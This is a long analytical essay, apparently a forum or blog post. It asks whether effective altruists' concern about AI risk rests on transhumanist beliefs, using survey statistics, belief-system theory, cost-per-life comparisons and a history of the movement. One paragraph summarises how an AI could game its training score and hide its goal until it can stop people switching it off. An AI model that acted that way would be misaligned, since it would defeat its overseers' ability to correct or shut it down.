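The people who would like to sign up include some who have not got around to it and some who live where it is unavailable. The few remaining respondents had never thought about cryonics or did not understand it. The apparent rise in sign-ups involves too few people to mean much (five in 2022, 24 in 2023 and 13 in 2024). Roughly 30% of respondents want cryonics or have arranged it, about as many refuse it, and a third are undecided. The 2024 results appeared in March 2025 and seem to be the latest. Screwtape opened another census in December 2025, but LessWrong's *Surveys* lists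 only the questionnaire.

Only some of these people are effective altruists. In 2023 Screwtape asked respondents whether they considered themselves members of the effective altruism community, and 153 people (28%) answered "yes", 188 (35%) "sorta" and 201 (37%) "no". The 2024 answers were similar, with 26% "yes" and 31% "sorta". Counting the "sorta" respondents as effective altruists more than doubles the size of the group and may well change its average view of cryonics.

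At most about 16% of the effective altruists in the 2023 census had signed up for cryonics or were finishing the paperwork. Only 24 people in the census had done so, and their overlap with the 153 who answered "yes" is unknown, so this limit assumes that all 24 were in that group. If effective altruists signed up at the same rate as everyone else, the number would be about seven. A larger group of 177 people either wanted cryonics or had already arranged it, and that group could have included all of the 153 or none of them. At the average rate, it would have included about 50.

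The Brain Preservation Foundation's *Interest in cryonics from the Less Wrong 2016 survey* analysed the answers of 2,565 people, scoring each from 0 to 5 for interest in cryonics and leaving out those who had never thought about it. People who identified with effective altruism scored higher on average than those who did not. This suggests that they were more likely to have signed up for cryonics, but their average could also be higher because fewer of them refused and more were "still considering it". The result therefore does not show how many effective altruists had signed up.

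The Brain Preservation Foundation's survey also found more interest in cryonics among people who worked with computers, and less among religious people and conservatives. If the effective altruists in the survey were more often secular programmers, that alone could account for their greater interest, so the survey doesn't show that effective altruism makes people want cryonics. The cause doesn't matter for counting transhumanists, but it does for any claim that the movement spreads transhumanist beliefs.

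A decade has passed since then. Screwtape has published the individual answers of respondents who allowed it. Anyone could use the 2023 or 2024 file to count how many self-described effective altruists want cryonics and check whether they still differ from other readers.

Counting cryonics sign-ups underestimates how many people want to live far longer than people do now. In the 2023 census, people who had signed up gave cryonics a median chance of success of 17.5%, while those who wanted to but hadn't got around to it gave it 30%. Greater confidence in cryonics therefore doesn't explain why the first group had signed up and the second hadn't. Procrastination, cost and distance all keep people from signing up, and many others don't sign up because they expect cryonics to fail. Effective altruists may also hold back because the money could go to charity. Even one who would dearly like a second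 life might decide that the fee would do more good if spent on bednets.

Counting everyone who wants cryonics is more inclusive than counting only those who have arranged it, but wanting cryonics is still narrower than transhumanism. The count misses people who hope for a treatment for ageing but don't expect cryonics to work. If the aim is to count supporters of radical enhancement, it also wrongly includes people like the woman who wants forty more years with her husband.

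The larger problem is that LessWrong's readers are an unusual group. Two of the community's founders, Yudkowsky and the economist Robin Hanson, have publicly promoted cryonics. In 2016, 47 respondents had signed up for cryonics or were finishing the paperwork, which the Brain Preservation Foundation puts at around 50,000 times the number expected from a group that small. However, 252 of the 1,766 people who answered another question (14%) named this side of LessWrong's philosophy as a major frustration with the site. By sex at birth, 89% of census respondents were male in 2023 and 92% in 2024. Brooks and colleagues found that men are more favourable to transhumanism, and Rethink Priorities found that men are more likely to agree with the statement on digital minds, so a sample like this will overestimate transhumanist belief in any group with more women.

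These figures exclude effective altruists who have never visited LessWrong, such as someone who came to the movement through a malaria charity. The census's 30% is therefore probably well above the share of all effective altruists who want cryonics. Rethink Priorities could measure the difference by adding the census's cryonics question to the EA Survey and comparing respondents who belong to LessWrong with those who do not.

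No one has measured how many effective altruists hold the belief that most people would recognise as transhumanism, which is that it would be good to go far beyond present human limits. The 27% who agreed about digital minds cannot be used as an estimate, since some of them may not want enhancement and many who do want it would have disagreed. It would not be surprising if most effective altruists favoured much longer and healthier lives, or if most had never thought about radical enhancement. Under Torres's stricter definition, transhumanists are more likely to be a minority. Someone who believes that we should create posthumans will usually expect them to account for a large part of the future's value, and only about a quarter of respondents took that view of nonbiological minds. However, this is an inference from a related question, and a survey that asked about creating posthumans could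 overturn it.

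## Combining the two figures

Nobody seems to have published a count of effective altruists who prioritise AI without holding transhumanist views, but we can estimate a minimum from two separate percentages. About 70% of respondents to the 2024 EA Survey rated AI risks a top or near-top priority, and in 2022, 27% agreed that most of the future's expected value lies in digital minds or other nonbiological beings. If we assume for now that agreement marks a transhumanist, and that both percentages describe the same 100 people, then at least 43 of them prioritise AI without being transhumanists, because at most 27 of the 70 who prioritise AI can be transhumanists.

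### What the totals guarantee

Let *a* be the share who prioritise AI, *d* the share who agree about digital minds, and *s* the share who prioritise AI without agreeing. Then

max(0, *a* − *d*) ≤ *s* ≤ min(*a*, 1 − *d*)

With *a* = 70% and *d* = 27%, the share must lie between 43% of all respondents, if the two groups overlap as much as possible, and 70%, if they overlap as little as possible. The minimum is 61% of the people who prioritise AI (43 ÷ 70), so a critic who assumed that everyone who prioritises AI values digital minds in this way would be wrong about at least 61% of them.

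The maximum is unrealistic because it would require everyone who agreed about digital minds to give AI a low rating. If the two beliefs were unrelated, the share would be 0.70 × 0.73, or about 51%. Ballan reports that the beliefs are positively associated, so the share is between 43% and 51%.

This range is narrow because so few people agree about digital minds. If the beliefs were unrelated, about 19 of the 27 would prioritise AI by chance. The strongest possible association could add only the other eight.

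### A worked example

Ballan does not give the size of the association, so a correlation of 0.3 will serve as an illustration. For two yes-or-no answers with correlation *r*, the share who say yes to both is

*ad* + *r* × √(*a*(1 − *a*) × *d*(1 − *d*))

which here is 0.189 + 0.3 × 0.203, or about 25%. The totals determine the other three cells.

| | Agree about digital minds | Do not agree | Total |
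|---|---|---|---|
| AI a top or near-top priority | 25% | 45% | 70% |
| AI a lower priority | 2% | 28% | 30% |
| Total | 27% | 73% | 100% |

The 45% who prioritise AI without agreeing about digital minds make up 64% of those who prioritise AI. Survey reports usually give correlations between answers on the full five-point scale, and these correlations tend to shrink when researchers reduce the answers to yes or no. If a correlation of 0.3 held between two underlying, normally distributed opinions, the 45% figure would rise to about 48%.

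A critic could fairly conclude from this table that nearly everyone with the transhumanist-sounding belief about digital minds worries about AI, since 25 out of 27 (93%) prioritise it. Brennan disputes the reverse inference, from prioritising AI to valuing digital minds. That inference is usually wrong here, because only 36% of people who prioritise AI value digital minds in this way, compared with 27% of everyone in the table.

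### Stricter questions

The same calculations work with stricter measures. "Did not agree" includes people with no opinion, but the count can be limited to the 43% of respondents who actively disagreed with the statement about digital minds in 2022. Concern about AI can likewise be limited to the 35% who rated it *the* top priority in 2024.

| Share of all respondents who… | Guaranteed minimum | Correlation of 0.3 | Beliefs unrelated |
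|---|---|---|---|
| rate AI top or near-top and do not agree about digital minds | 43% | 45% | 51% |
| rate AI top or near-top and actively disagree | 13% | 23% | 30% |
| rate AI top and do not agree | 8% | 19% | 26% |
| rate AI top and actively disagree | 0% | 8% | 15% |

The minimum overlap falls quickly because it is only the amount by which the two groups' percentages add up to more than 100%. The 70% who prioritise AI and the 73% who do not agree add up to 143%, so at least 43% must belong to both groups. Counting only active disagreement lowers the sum to 113% and the minimum to 13%. Counting only top ratings for AI instead gives a sum of 108% and a minimum of 8%. Top ratings and active disagreement together add up to 78%, so those two groups need not overlap at all.

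A low minimum means that the totals cannot rule out a small overlap, not that the combination is rare. When only active disagreement counts, for example, the share could be as low as 13%, but only if everyone who gave AI a lower priority also rejected the claim about digital minds. That would be very odd, since many of these people presumably have no opinion about digital minds. For the stricter questions, the answer depends on how strongly the two views are associated, so the missing table matters much more for them.

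If the correlation were 0.3, about a third of the people who rate AI top or near-top (23 out of 70) would actively reject the statement about digital minds. They would be a minority, but Brennan could still fairly call their view "not uncommon."

### How tightly the beliefs are bundled

In *The nature of belief systems in mass publics*, the political scientist Philip Converse (1964) defines a belief system as a set of ideas and attitudes held together by "constraint". Static constraint is how well an observer who knows one of a person's attitudes can predict the others. Dynamic constraint is the probability that a person who changes their mind about one idea will have to adjust another. The critics' claim that AI concern belongs to a bundle of beliefs is a claim about constraint, which Converse treats as a matter of degree.

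The best evidence of static constraint among effective altruists comes from *EA Survey*, which reports correlations of 0.21 to 0.47 between answers to four statements on the long-term future, digital minds, low-probability interventions and neutrality about risk. Squaring these figures shows that answers to one statement account for 4% to 22% of the variation in answers to another. The beliefs go together, but anyone who guessed a respondent's view of digital minds from their view of the long-term future would often be wrong.

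For comparison, Clearer Thinking, an organisation that studies reasoning and decision-making, asked people about 16 concerns over AI. The correlations among them averaged 0.48, slightly higher than the strongest correlation among the effective altruists' four ideas, and a single general factor accounted for about half of the variation. Close correlations are unsurprising there, since all 16 questions concern one subject. The four ideas look more like related but separate views than like expressions of one attitude.

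Converse's own figures are harder to compare because they use a different statistic, gamma, which is also high when one belief implies another but not the reverse. On domestic issues such as employment and aid to education, the average gamma was 0.53 among candidates for the United States Congress in 1958, and 0.23 among the public. An ordinary correlation for effective altruists cannot be placed on the same scale to show that they fall between the two groups. The worked example above has an ordinary correlation of 0.3 and a gamma of about 0.77. A critic could cite 0.77 as proof that the beliefs are very closely linked, although 64% of those who prioritise AI in that table do not agree about digital minds.

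The contrast between candidates and the public is still useful. Converse argued that observers wrongly assume that beliefs which go together among political leaders also go together among their supporters. For instance, a legislator who wanted to cut taxes would probably oppose expanding welfare services, but ordinary Americans who favoured expanding these services tended to be more insistent on cutting taxes. A critic who learns what effective altruists believe from the movement's best-known philosophers could make the same mistake.

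However, effective altruists may be more like Converse's candidates than his public. Many of them spend a lot of time reading and arguing about these ideas, and Converse thought that merely thinking about a set of beliefs tends to make them more consistent with each other. Rethink Priorities could check this by calculating the correlations separately for highly engaged and less engaged respondents. If the link between AI priority and digital minds were much stronger among the highly engaged, the critics' account would fit the movement's core better than its membership as a whole.

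Converse thought that constraint comes more from social sources than from logic, because people tend to receive ideas in "packages" and learn "what goes with what" without necessarily learning why. An effective altruist might come across the arguments about AI and about digital minds in the same books or at the same meetings, and accept both. The resulting correlation would look the same as one produced by careful reasoning from one belief to the other.

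A group's combination of beliefs and practices can also surprise outsiders. The Shakers, an American religious sect, practised celibacy, plain dress and withdrawal from the secular world, but they prized new technology and built a prototype of the washing machine. This surprised visitors who knew the Amish and expected the Shakers to reject such things. Similarly, the apparent fit between fearing AI and hoping for posthumans is poor evidence that the same people do both.

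More recently, researchers have represented belief systems as networks, in which each belief is a point and each association is a line between two points. Such a network could be used to test the claim that transhumanism is the "backbone" of the bundle. If it is, transhumanism should be closely linked to most of the other beliefs, and the links among those beliefs should weaken once researchers control for it. The EA Survey can't be used for this test because it contains no question about transhumanism. A single network for the whole movement could also be misleading if different groups of members connected the same beliefs differently.

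Even a good network would describe only static constraint. To measure dynamic constraint, researchers would have to follow the same people over time and see whether those who changed their minds about enhancement also changed their minds about AI.

### Where the calculation could go wrong

The 70% and 27% figures come from different years and mostly different people. If agreement about digital minds had risen to 30% by 2024, the minimum would fall from 43% to 40%, and the figure that assumes the two beliefs are unrelated would fall from 51% to 49%. Even if agreement had risen to 37%, the minimum would be 33%, still nearly half of those who prioritised AI.

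This problem is easy to fix, because the 2024 survey included both questions. In the comments on *Please take the EA Survey 2024*, the survey's organisers encourage movement builders and other decision-makers to request specific results, and say they can often produce a custom analysis within a day. A table of AI ratings against answers about digital minds would give a count instead of limits.

The choice of threshold is a more serious difficulty. Agreement about digital minds corresponds to one meaning of transhumanism, and using a more popular belief would produce a very different result. If 60% of effective altruists thought it would be good to go far beyond present human limits, the guaranteed minimum would be only 10%, and the figure would be 28% if the beliefs were unrelated. If 80% thought so, the guaranteed minimum would be zero. The 43% result therefore supports Brennan on posthuman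 value but is little evidence about radical enhancement, which is closer to Brennan's own definition of transhumanism.

Not all respondents are effective altruists, either. The invitation to the 2024 survey welcomed anyone who broadly identified with the movement or was engaged with its community, "however loosely". If 10% of respondents were not effective altruists, and all of them prioritised AI without agreeing about digital minds, removing them would lower the minimum from 43% to about 37% (33 ÷ 90). The true effect is probably much smaller, since casual respondents are unlikely to have all answered this way.

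People who reached the survey through LessWrong probably had little effect on its results, too. Rethink Priorities' *Demographics*, an analysis of the 2020 survey, reports that only 90 of 2,056 respondents (about 4%) came through LessWrong or the Reddit forum for Slate Star Codex, Scott Alexander's earlier blog. If the proportion was similar in 2022, leaving these people out could lower agreement about digital minds from 27% to no lower than 24%. Some LessWrong members will have arrived by other routes, though, so the survey should also be broken down by membership to check whether they dominate it.

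Some answers did vary with how respondents reached the survey. In 2020, 57% of those who came from the EA Forum gave a longtermist cause their highest rating (including ties), compared with 25% of those who came through Giving What We Can. The Giving What We Can group contained only 37 people, but the gap shows how much a survey's results could depend on where its organisers advertise.

### Questions for a direct survey

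*Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (2025) is a precedent for asking about AI risk and a related philosophical belief in one questionnaire. It asked 111 AI experts to rate statements about AI, including that AGI (artificial general intelligence) is too far away to worry about and that some AIs may be "moral patients", beings whose welfare matters for its own sake. It also plots how answers to each statement varied with answers to the others. To check Brennan's claim, researchers would also need to publish how many people gave each combination of answers.

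Four questions would be enough:

1. How much priority should effective altruists give to preventing a catastrophe caused by advanced AI? (The EA Survey's five-point scale would do, and the word "catastrophe" would exclude people who are worried mainly about jobs.)
2. Would it be good for people to use technology to go far beyond present human limits of lifespan, intelligence and body?
3. Should we create posthumans, meaning beings so altered or so differently made that they are no longer human in the present sense?
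4. Do you consider yourself a transhumanist?

The second question tests something close to Brennan's definition, the third tests Torres's, and the fourth covers self-description. The second and third should each offer five levels of agreement and a separate answer for people who have never thought about it, so that readers can distinguish indifference from neutrality and rejection. Publishing the full table of answers would let either side recalculate the result with a different definition.

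The sample need not be large. If the earlier figure holds, about 770 of 1,100 randomly drawn respondents would rate AI as a top or near-top priority, and the margin of error for the share of that group who are not transhumanists would be at most 3.5 percentage points. For the roughly 385 who would rate AI the top priority, the margin would be about five points. The 2024 EA Survey had nearly twice as many respondents, but they chose to take part and were not drawn at random.

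Researchers could draw names from the movement's newsletter, pledge and conference lists, remove duplicates, and ask each person whether they consider themselves an effective altruist. Nonresponse could still cause error. If 60% answered and half of them fit Brennan's description, the true share could in principle be anywhere from 30% to 70%. The 2020 survey gives some reason to expect a smaller error. Rethink Priorities used respondents who declined further surveys as a rough guide to people who do not respond at all. Of those who declined, 46% gave a longtermist cause their highest rating, compared with 53% of those most willing to be contacted again.

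## Whether the arguments for AI concern depend on transhumanist premises

Most arguments for AI concern do not need a transhumanist premise, although a famous one by Bostrom appeals to the possibility of enormous numbers of digital minds. We can check this by listing an argument's premises, removing any that recommend going far beyond present human limits or place the future's value in posthumans, and seeing whether the conclusion still follows.

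The argument's conclusion must be that preventing an AI catastrophe deserves high priority. An argument that showed only that it would be bad if AI killed everyone would pass the test too easily, because nearly every moral view implies this. The test also can't reveal anyone's motives, since an effective altruist might talk about people alive today while caring mostly about digital minds. One could check by asking whether they would still prioritise AI if posthumans turned out to be impossible.

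### Believing that superhuman AI is possible

AI concern requires some unusual beliefs about technology. Shulman and Thornley give a typical account of the danger in *How Much Should Governments Pay to Prevent Catastrophes?* Developers train an AI system by scoring its outputs and adjusting it to score higher, but they find it very hard to devise a score that captures what they want. One system paused a game of Tetris forever to avoid losing. Another, trained to reach a coin at the right-hand side of a video game, learned instead to go as far right as possible, wherever the coin was. These failures did little harm because people could switch the systems off or change the scoring. A far more capable system would have reason to behave well in training and hide its goal until it could prevent people from switching it off.

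This account has three premises: AI systems could become more capable than people, they could acquire goals that nobody intended, and people might then be unable to stop them. None of these implies that human beings should be changed. Someone who thinks people should live about eighty years and then die could accept all three. So could someone who thinks no machine will ever have feelings, since a system could design a deadly virus without feeling anything.

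A critic might cite Brennan against this. Brennan lists assumptions that Yudkowsky, who wants to halt AI research, shares with the technology investor Marc Andreessen, who wants to speed it up. Both assume that human minds aren't unique, that the future will soon become very strange, that AI will do much to shape it, and that intelligences descended from humanity can and should spread across the stars. Only the last assumption includes a hope for the future, and Shulman and Thornley's account of the danger doesn't use it.

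### The danger to people alive now

The simplest argument is that AI might kill people who are alive today. Alexander (2022), in *“Long-Termism” vs. “Existential Risk”*, warned readers under about 50 that it might kill "you and everyone you know". He thought this would persuade more people than asking them to care about their descendants in the year 30,000. Slow Boring's *What's long-term about "longtermism"?* also presents existential risk as important "even without big philosophy ideas". In *Full speed ahead*, Häggström, who is 58, worries that AI will kill him before he reaches 65.

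This argument contains no transhumanist premise, but it works only if someone can reduce the danger cheaply enough to make it a priority. Suppose that a programme costs $10 billion and that the world has 8.2 billion people. If the programme cuts the risk of extinction by 0.1 percentage point, the cost per expected life saved is

$10 billion ÷ (8.2 billion × 0.001) ≈ $1,220

If it cuts the risk by only 0.01 point, the cost is about $12,200.

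Effective altruists often compare such figures with those of GiveWell, which looks for the charities that save or improve the most lives per dollar. GiveWell's *Our Top Charities* puts the average cost of saving a life at $3,500 for vitamin A supplements, $4,000 for malaria medicine, $4,500 for vaccination incentives and $5,500 for bednets. The AI programme matches bednets if it cuts the risk by about 0.022 of a point. It costs much less per life saved than any of the four if it cuts the risk by 0.1 point, and much more if it cuts the risk by 0.01.

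The comparison is rough. GiveWell (2021) explains that its figures are averages for past grants, rounded up to the nearest $500, and that future grants will probably save fewer lives per dollar. Malaria also kills mainly young children, who might otherwise live another 60 years, while the average person alive today has about 40 years left. Counting years instead of lives would raise the AI programme's $1,220 to the equivalent of about $1,830, still well below GiveWell's range.

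The size of the cut in risk is far more uncertain. Lifland (2022), in *Prioritizing x-risks may require caring about future people*, used an old estimate from 80,000 Hours, a nonprofit that gives career advice to people who want to do good. It had estimated that spending another $100 million a year could reduce AI risk by 1%. Lifland assumed that the spending would continue for 30 years, and that the 1% was a share of a 10% risk, so the risk would fall by 0.1 percentage point. With 8 billion people, the cost is

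$3 billion ÷ (8 billion × 0.001) = $375 per life

Lifland did not conclude that AI is clearly the best cause for someone who cares only about people alive now. These estimates could easily be wrong by a factor of 10 or 100, and a similarly rough estimate for animal welfare came to $450 for the equivalent of a human life. In the comments, a writer for the 80,000 Hours newsletter agreed that making existential risk the *top* priority probably depends on caring significantly about future people. The first billion dollars might do a great deal of good, but later money might do 10 to 100 times less. At 10 times less, Lifland's $375 would become $3,750, which is within GiveWell's range, and at 100 times less it would become $37,500, which would make bednets clearly better.

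Another commenter pointed out that these calculations exaggerate the benefit to people alive now if the catastrophe is many decades away, because many of them will have died of other causes by then. People who expect superhuman AI within ten years can largely ignore this point.

Governments face an easier standard. Shulman and Thornley consider a set of measures against nuclear war, engineered pandemics and AI disasters that would cost the United States less than $400 billion over ten years. They assume the measures would cut the risk of a catastrophe that kills at least 5 billion people by 0.1 percentage point. This would save at least 181,500 American lives in expectation, at a cost of about $2.2 million each. The US Department of Transportation values a life at $7 million or more when it assesses safety rules. Even after heavy discounting for the ten-year wait, the benefits come to $646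 billion, and about 80% of them go to Americans already alive.

AI safety and governance account for at most $10 billion of the cost. On the same assumptions, this spending would pay for itself if it reduced the risk by 0.0016 of a percentage point, or about 1 in 65,000, so a voter could support it for purely selfish reasons.

Lifland objects that effective altruists should compare a cause with the best ways of helping anyone in the world, rather than with what a government will pay to protect its own citizens. The full set of measures would save at least 5 million lives worldwide at a cost of up to $80,000 each, which is much more than GiveWell's figures. Shulman and Thornley think a cut of 0.5 percentage points is more realistic, but that would still cost up to $16,000 per life. Their argument is a good reason for governments to act, but it doesn't show that effective altruists should move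 their own donations from bednets to AI.

### Longer lives as a reason to hurry

Adding a transhumanist premise to the argument from present lives can make it weaker. Bostrom (2026), in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, considers only the interests of people who already exist. Bostrom assumes that they have an average of 40 years left, and that superintelligence could extend this to 1,400 years by keeping everyone as healthy as a 20-year-old. If *x* is the chance that launching superintelligence kills everyone at once, launching it raises life expectancy when

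(1 − *x*) × 1,400 > 40

which is true for any risk below about 97%. If superintelligence would add only 20 years to people's lives, the condition becomes (1 − *x*) × 60 > 40, and the highest acceptable risk falls to about 33%. If it would add nothing, any risk at all would reduce life expectancy.

A person who expects and wants radically longer lives therefore has a reason to accept dangers that someone content with an ordinary lifespan would refuse. The calculation compares launching now with never launching. When Bostrom allows for waiting while safety research makes progress, he finds that short delays are often best, and that longer delays are best if the risk is high and safety improves slowly. Häggström nevertheless reads the paper as an argument for accelerating AI, and calls that position abhorrent in present circumstances. Bostrom wrote in *Optimal timing for superintelligence*,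 a LessWrong discussion of the paper, that he would not argue that it is correct to consider only existing people.

The philosopher William MacAskill, one of the founders of effective altruism, had foreseen the problem in a reply to Alexander. He feared that people who learned how much AI matters, but weren't longtermists, might want to speed it up because they thought the promise of "a digital immortality of bliss" outweighed a small risk of disaster.

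### Future generations of ordinary humans

Most people also care to some degree about what happens after their deaths. Shulman and Thornley set out the best-known argument that losing future generations would be an overwhelming moral loss. Its premises are that the expected number of future people is enormous, that their lives will be good on average, and that a future with more good lives is better. All three could be true even if future people live, work and die much as we do.

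Suppose that extinction would prevent the births of 100 billion ordinary humans. At the present rate of about 130 million births a year, this many people would be born in less than 800 years. If they count equally, the programme that reduced the risk by only 0.01 percentage point now costs

$10 billion ÷ (108.2 billion × 0.0001) ≈ $924

per expected life, instead of $12,200. It becomes several times cheaper than bednets, without a single posthuman. If each future person counted only a tenth as much as a living one, the cost would be about $5,500, the same as bednets.

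Philosophy matters more to the dispute between longtermists and Torres than Brennan allows. Brennan argues that the two sides really disagree about whether AI is likely to kill us all, and that philosophy "doesn't really enter into it". If the programme cuts the risk by 0.1 percentage points, it does more good than bednets whether or not future people count. But if it cuts the risk by 0.01 percentage points, the choice depends on how much they count, and so on whether it is bad for people never to be born. Many people think it isn't, and they can reject the argument without having any opinion on human enhancement.

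Extinction might matter for other reasons. In the comments on Lifland, Alexander wrote that his longtermism depends on a feeling that "the human race going extinct would be extra bad", even compared with billions of deaths. Someone could feel this because extinction would end every language, family and religion, or because earlier generations worked to build something they expected to last.

MacAskill's *What We Owe the Future* (2022) uses a much larger number than 100 billion. If humanity lasts a million years, as a typical mammal species does, and the population stays about the same size, some 80 trillion people are still to come. With that number, the programme with the smaller effect would cost about $1.25 per life. In a passage that Brennan quotes, Torres complains that longtermists consider the non-birth of "trillions and trillions" a greater tragedy than eight billion deaths. That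 is a serious objection to longtermism, but it would apply equally if all those trillions were ordinary people on Earth.

### Bostrom's astronomical numbers

The best-known argument that does count digital lives comes from Bostrom (2003), in *Astronomical Waste*. Bostrom estimated how many people could live in the Virgo Supercluster, the group of galaxies that includes our own:

1. The supercluster contains about 10¹³ stars.
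2. Advanced computers built around a star could perform about 10⁴² operations per second.
3. A human brain performs about 10¹⁷ operations per second or fewer.
4. The stars could therefore run 10¹³ × 10⁴² ÷ 10¹⁷ = 10³⁸ human minds at once.

If each life lasts about a century, every century of delay in settling the supercluster loses 10³⁸ potential lives. This figure depends on step 2 or something like it, so the argument fails the test in this form. Bostrom also gave a more cautious estimate, in which each star supports 10 billion biological humans. That makes 10²³ people, a thousand trillion times fewer, but still over ten trillion potential lives lost for every second of delay. This version requires space settlement, but not digital minds or enhancement.

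Bostrom's main conclusion is that utilitarians, who want to maximise total wellbeing, should put safety before speed. This conclusion does not depend on which figure is right. Galaxies last for billions of years, so a delay of 10 million years wastes at most about 1% of the time available. Raising the chance of surviving to use that time by one percentage point is therefore worth at least as much as avoiding the delay. The number of people per century affects both values equally, so it cancels out of the comparison.

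The digital figure does matter when the chance of making a difference is extremely small. The table gives the smallest cut in extinction risk that would make a $10 billion programme as cost-effective as bednets at $5,500 per life saved.

| Lives at stake | Smallest worthwhile cut in risk |
|---|---|
| 8.2 billion people alive now | 1 in 4,500 |
| The same, plus 100 billion future humans | 1 in 60,000 |
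| 80 trillion future humans | 1 in 44 million |
| 10²³ biological humans across the supercluster | 1 in 55 quadrillion |
| 10³⁸ digital minds | 1 in 5.5 × 10³¹ |

Someone who thinks that $10 billion could reduce the risk from AI by one chance in a million does not need to count digital minds, or even assume space settlement, to prefer spending it on AI rather than bednets. Counting digital minds changes that choice only if the chance is below about one in 55 quadrillion. Anyone who bases a career on such odds is relying heavily on digital minds, but Brennan doubts that many people do so. People who worry about AI usually expect it well before 2100, and Brennan knows of no significant number who think it almost impossible but work on it anyway for the sake of potential digital minds.

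Whether people value digital minds could also affect which risks they prioritize. A disaster might end technology forever but leave a billion farmers alive. Someone who valued digital minds might fear this almost as much as extinction, while someone who valued only ordinary human lives would probably find extinction far worse.

### Fear of suffering on a large scale

Some people fear AI because it might create suffering. Shulman and Thornley note that some longtermists, such as the writer Magnus Vinding, put preventing future suffering ahead of ensuring that future generations exist. If computers can host minds that feel, they could one day host trillions of miserable ones, created for work or experiments and copied whenever their owners wanted more.

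This argument relies on one of the beliefs behind Bostrom's larger figure, that digital minds are possible and could be extremely numerous, but not on the hope that they will be created. Someone who accepts the argument may want nobody to create digital minds.

The fear of suffering doesn't have to involve digital minds, either. AI could help a dictatorship watch and punish its citizens for centuries, or allow farmers to confine many more animals at lower cost. Neither scenario depends on a transhumanist premise. However, someone who cares only about preventing suffering may not be especially worried about extinction. In *Existential Risks*, Bostrom (2002) acknowledges that counting extinction as a disaster assumes that being alive isn't worse than not existing. Lifland quotes a post warning that people who focus on the worst outcomes can't expect the same projects to serve both present and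 future people.

### Failure to become posthuman

Critics have better evidence in Bostrom's account of existential risk. Three of his four categories describe humanity's potential in terms of posthumanity.

| Category | What happens | Is it still a disaster if posthumans have no special value? |
|---|---|---|
| Bang | Intelligent life dies out fairly suddenly | Yes |
| Crunch | Human life continues but can never become posthuman | Only if people lose something else, such as civilisation |
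| Shriek | Posthumans arise, but only a very narrow and poor range of what was possible | Yes, if it harms people, as a permanent tyranny would |
| Whimper | A posthuman civilisation gradually loses the things we value | Yes, if those things include ordinary ones such as love and happiness |

A peaceful and prosperous world that permanently gave up human enhancement would be an existential disaster under Bostrom's definition of a crunch. One of Bostrom's examples is a religious or ecological movement that takes over the world and stops technological progress. Bostrom also treats avoiding these disasters as a way of improving "our chances of creating a posthuman world". A critic is therefore right that transhumanist values shaped the original concept. *Existential risk is badly named*, a post on the EA Forum, argues that most ethical views support preventing extinction, while concern about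 permanent stagnation depends much more on what kind of future a person considers desirable.

AI, however, appears mainly where those values matter least. Bostrom lists "badly programmed superintelligence" as a bang. His example is a machine that is told to solve a mathematical problem and turns the solar system into a calculator, killing everyone. He considers a crunch much less likely than a bang, and recommends not letting it dominate our thinking. AI also appears among the shrieks, which he thinks have a substantial probability. Someone with no interest in posthumans would still fear a machine that ruled living people badly, but would not regret the better posthuman worlds it prevented.

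People's views on a permanent ban would help distinguish these motives. Suppose the world could ban superhuman AI forever, and enforce the ban with little effort or expense. Someone who fears only extinction should welcome the ban, but someone who wants a posthuman future might see it as a disaster in itself if AI were the only way to get there. Bostrom observes that even Yudkowsky and his co-author Nate Soares, who want a worldwide ban with no end date, seem to favour building superintelligence eventually, after a very long delay. But a person could share their fear of AI without sharing that hope, and want the ban to last forever.

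### Ord and MacAskill

*The Precipice* (2020), by the philosopher Toby Ord, is one of the books that did most to spread concern about existential risk. Ord defines an existential catastrophe as the destruction of humanity's long-term potential, without Bostrom's reference to posthumanity. According to Shulman and Thornley, he reached his estimate of a 10% risk from AI over the next century by giving human-level AI a 50% chance of arriving in that time and a 20% chance of causing an existential catastrophe if it did. Neither probability depends on a view about what humans ought to become. Ord's moral case appeals to the deaths of people now living, to what we owe past generations, and to the value of the future.

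Later in the book Ord does express transhumanist hopes. He imagines people settling other stars, and suggests that keeping humanity as it is forever could waste much of its potential. A reader who rejected these hopes would have to lower their estimate of the future's value, perhaps enormously. But many millions of years of ordinary life on Earth would remain, and the estimated 10% risk would not change. Ord's book is therefore good evidence that a leading effective altruist holds both beliefs, but it does little to show that concern about AI depends on transhumanism.

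MacAskill's argument depends even less on such hopes, because his figure of 80 trillion people assumes an ordinary population and a typical species lifespan. His book also discusses space settlement and digital people, which would make the future far larger. In his reply to Alexander, MacAskill says that AI takeover is only a small part of the book, and that global catastrophes would deserve far more attention even if everyone cared only about the next 20 years.

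MacAskill thinks that humanity could lose a large share of the future's value even if AI does what its makers want, because they could use it to fix bad values in place permanently. This worry is harder to classify, because the size of the loss depends on how good the future could otherwise have been. A reader who expects a magnificent posthuman civilisation will put the loss much higher than one who expects more centuries like this one. But people can see the loss as a catastrophe without hoping for posthumans. If the makers had lived in 1700 and had fixed their own values in place, slavery might still be legal today.

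## How effective altruists came to take up AI risk

Effective altruists learned about AI risk largely from transhumanists, though most arguments for concern about AI don't depend on transhumanist beliefs. Some founders of the movement's first organisations already knew Bostrom and his work well. Holden Karnofsky, who later ran the movement's main funder, heard the same ideas in 2007, publicly doubted them for years, and changed his mind between 2012 and 2015. This history only partly supports critics' conclusion that transhumanism was the movement's purpose from the start.

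### From the Extropians to LessWrong

In the 1990s, Bostrom, Yudkowsky and Hanson took part in an email list where the Extropians argued about their ideas. Many Extropians were libertarians who distrusted government and wanted new technology as fast as possible. Mollie Gleiberman, then a doctoral student at the University of Antwerp, writes in her working paper *Effective Altruism* (2023) that their politics had become a liability for other transhumanists by the end of the decade. Bostrom and the philosopher David Pearce founded the World Transhumanist Association in 1998, hoping to make transhumanism respectable. In 2002 the sociologist James Hughes advised transhumanists to accept government action to make the new technologies safe and distribute them fairly.

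Yudkowsky founded the Singularity Institute for Artificial Intelligence in 2000, originally to build superhuman AI rather than to warn people about it. In 2002 the institute was telling donors that such an AI could solve cancer, AIDS and world hunger, and it asked, "Is there anywhere else where a small donation would do more good?" In 2006 the gerontologist Aubrey de Grey similarly argued that helping to cure ageing would save more lives than anything else, because more than 100,000 people die every day of causes that almost never kill the young. Transhumanists were therefore comparing causes by how much good each would do before effective altruism had a name.

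The Singularity Institute later turned to making AI safe, and in 2013 it became the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI). Gleiberman considers the new emphasis on safety a rebranding of the old goals. That may be true of some transhumanists, but it fits Yudkowsky poorly today, since he calls for a worldwide ban on superhuman AI and would be unlikely to do so if he still wanted to build it soon.

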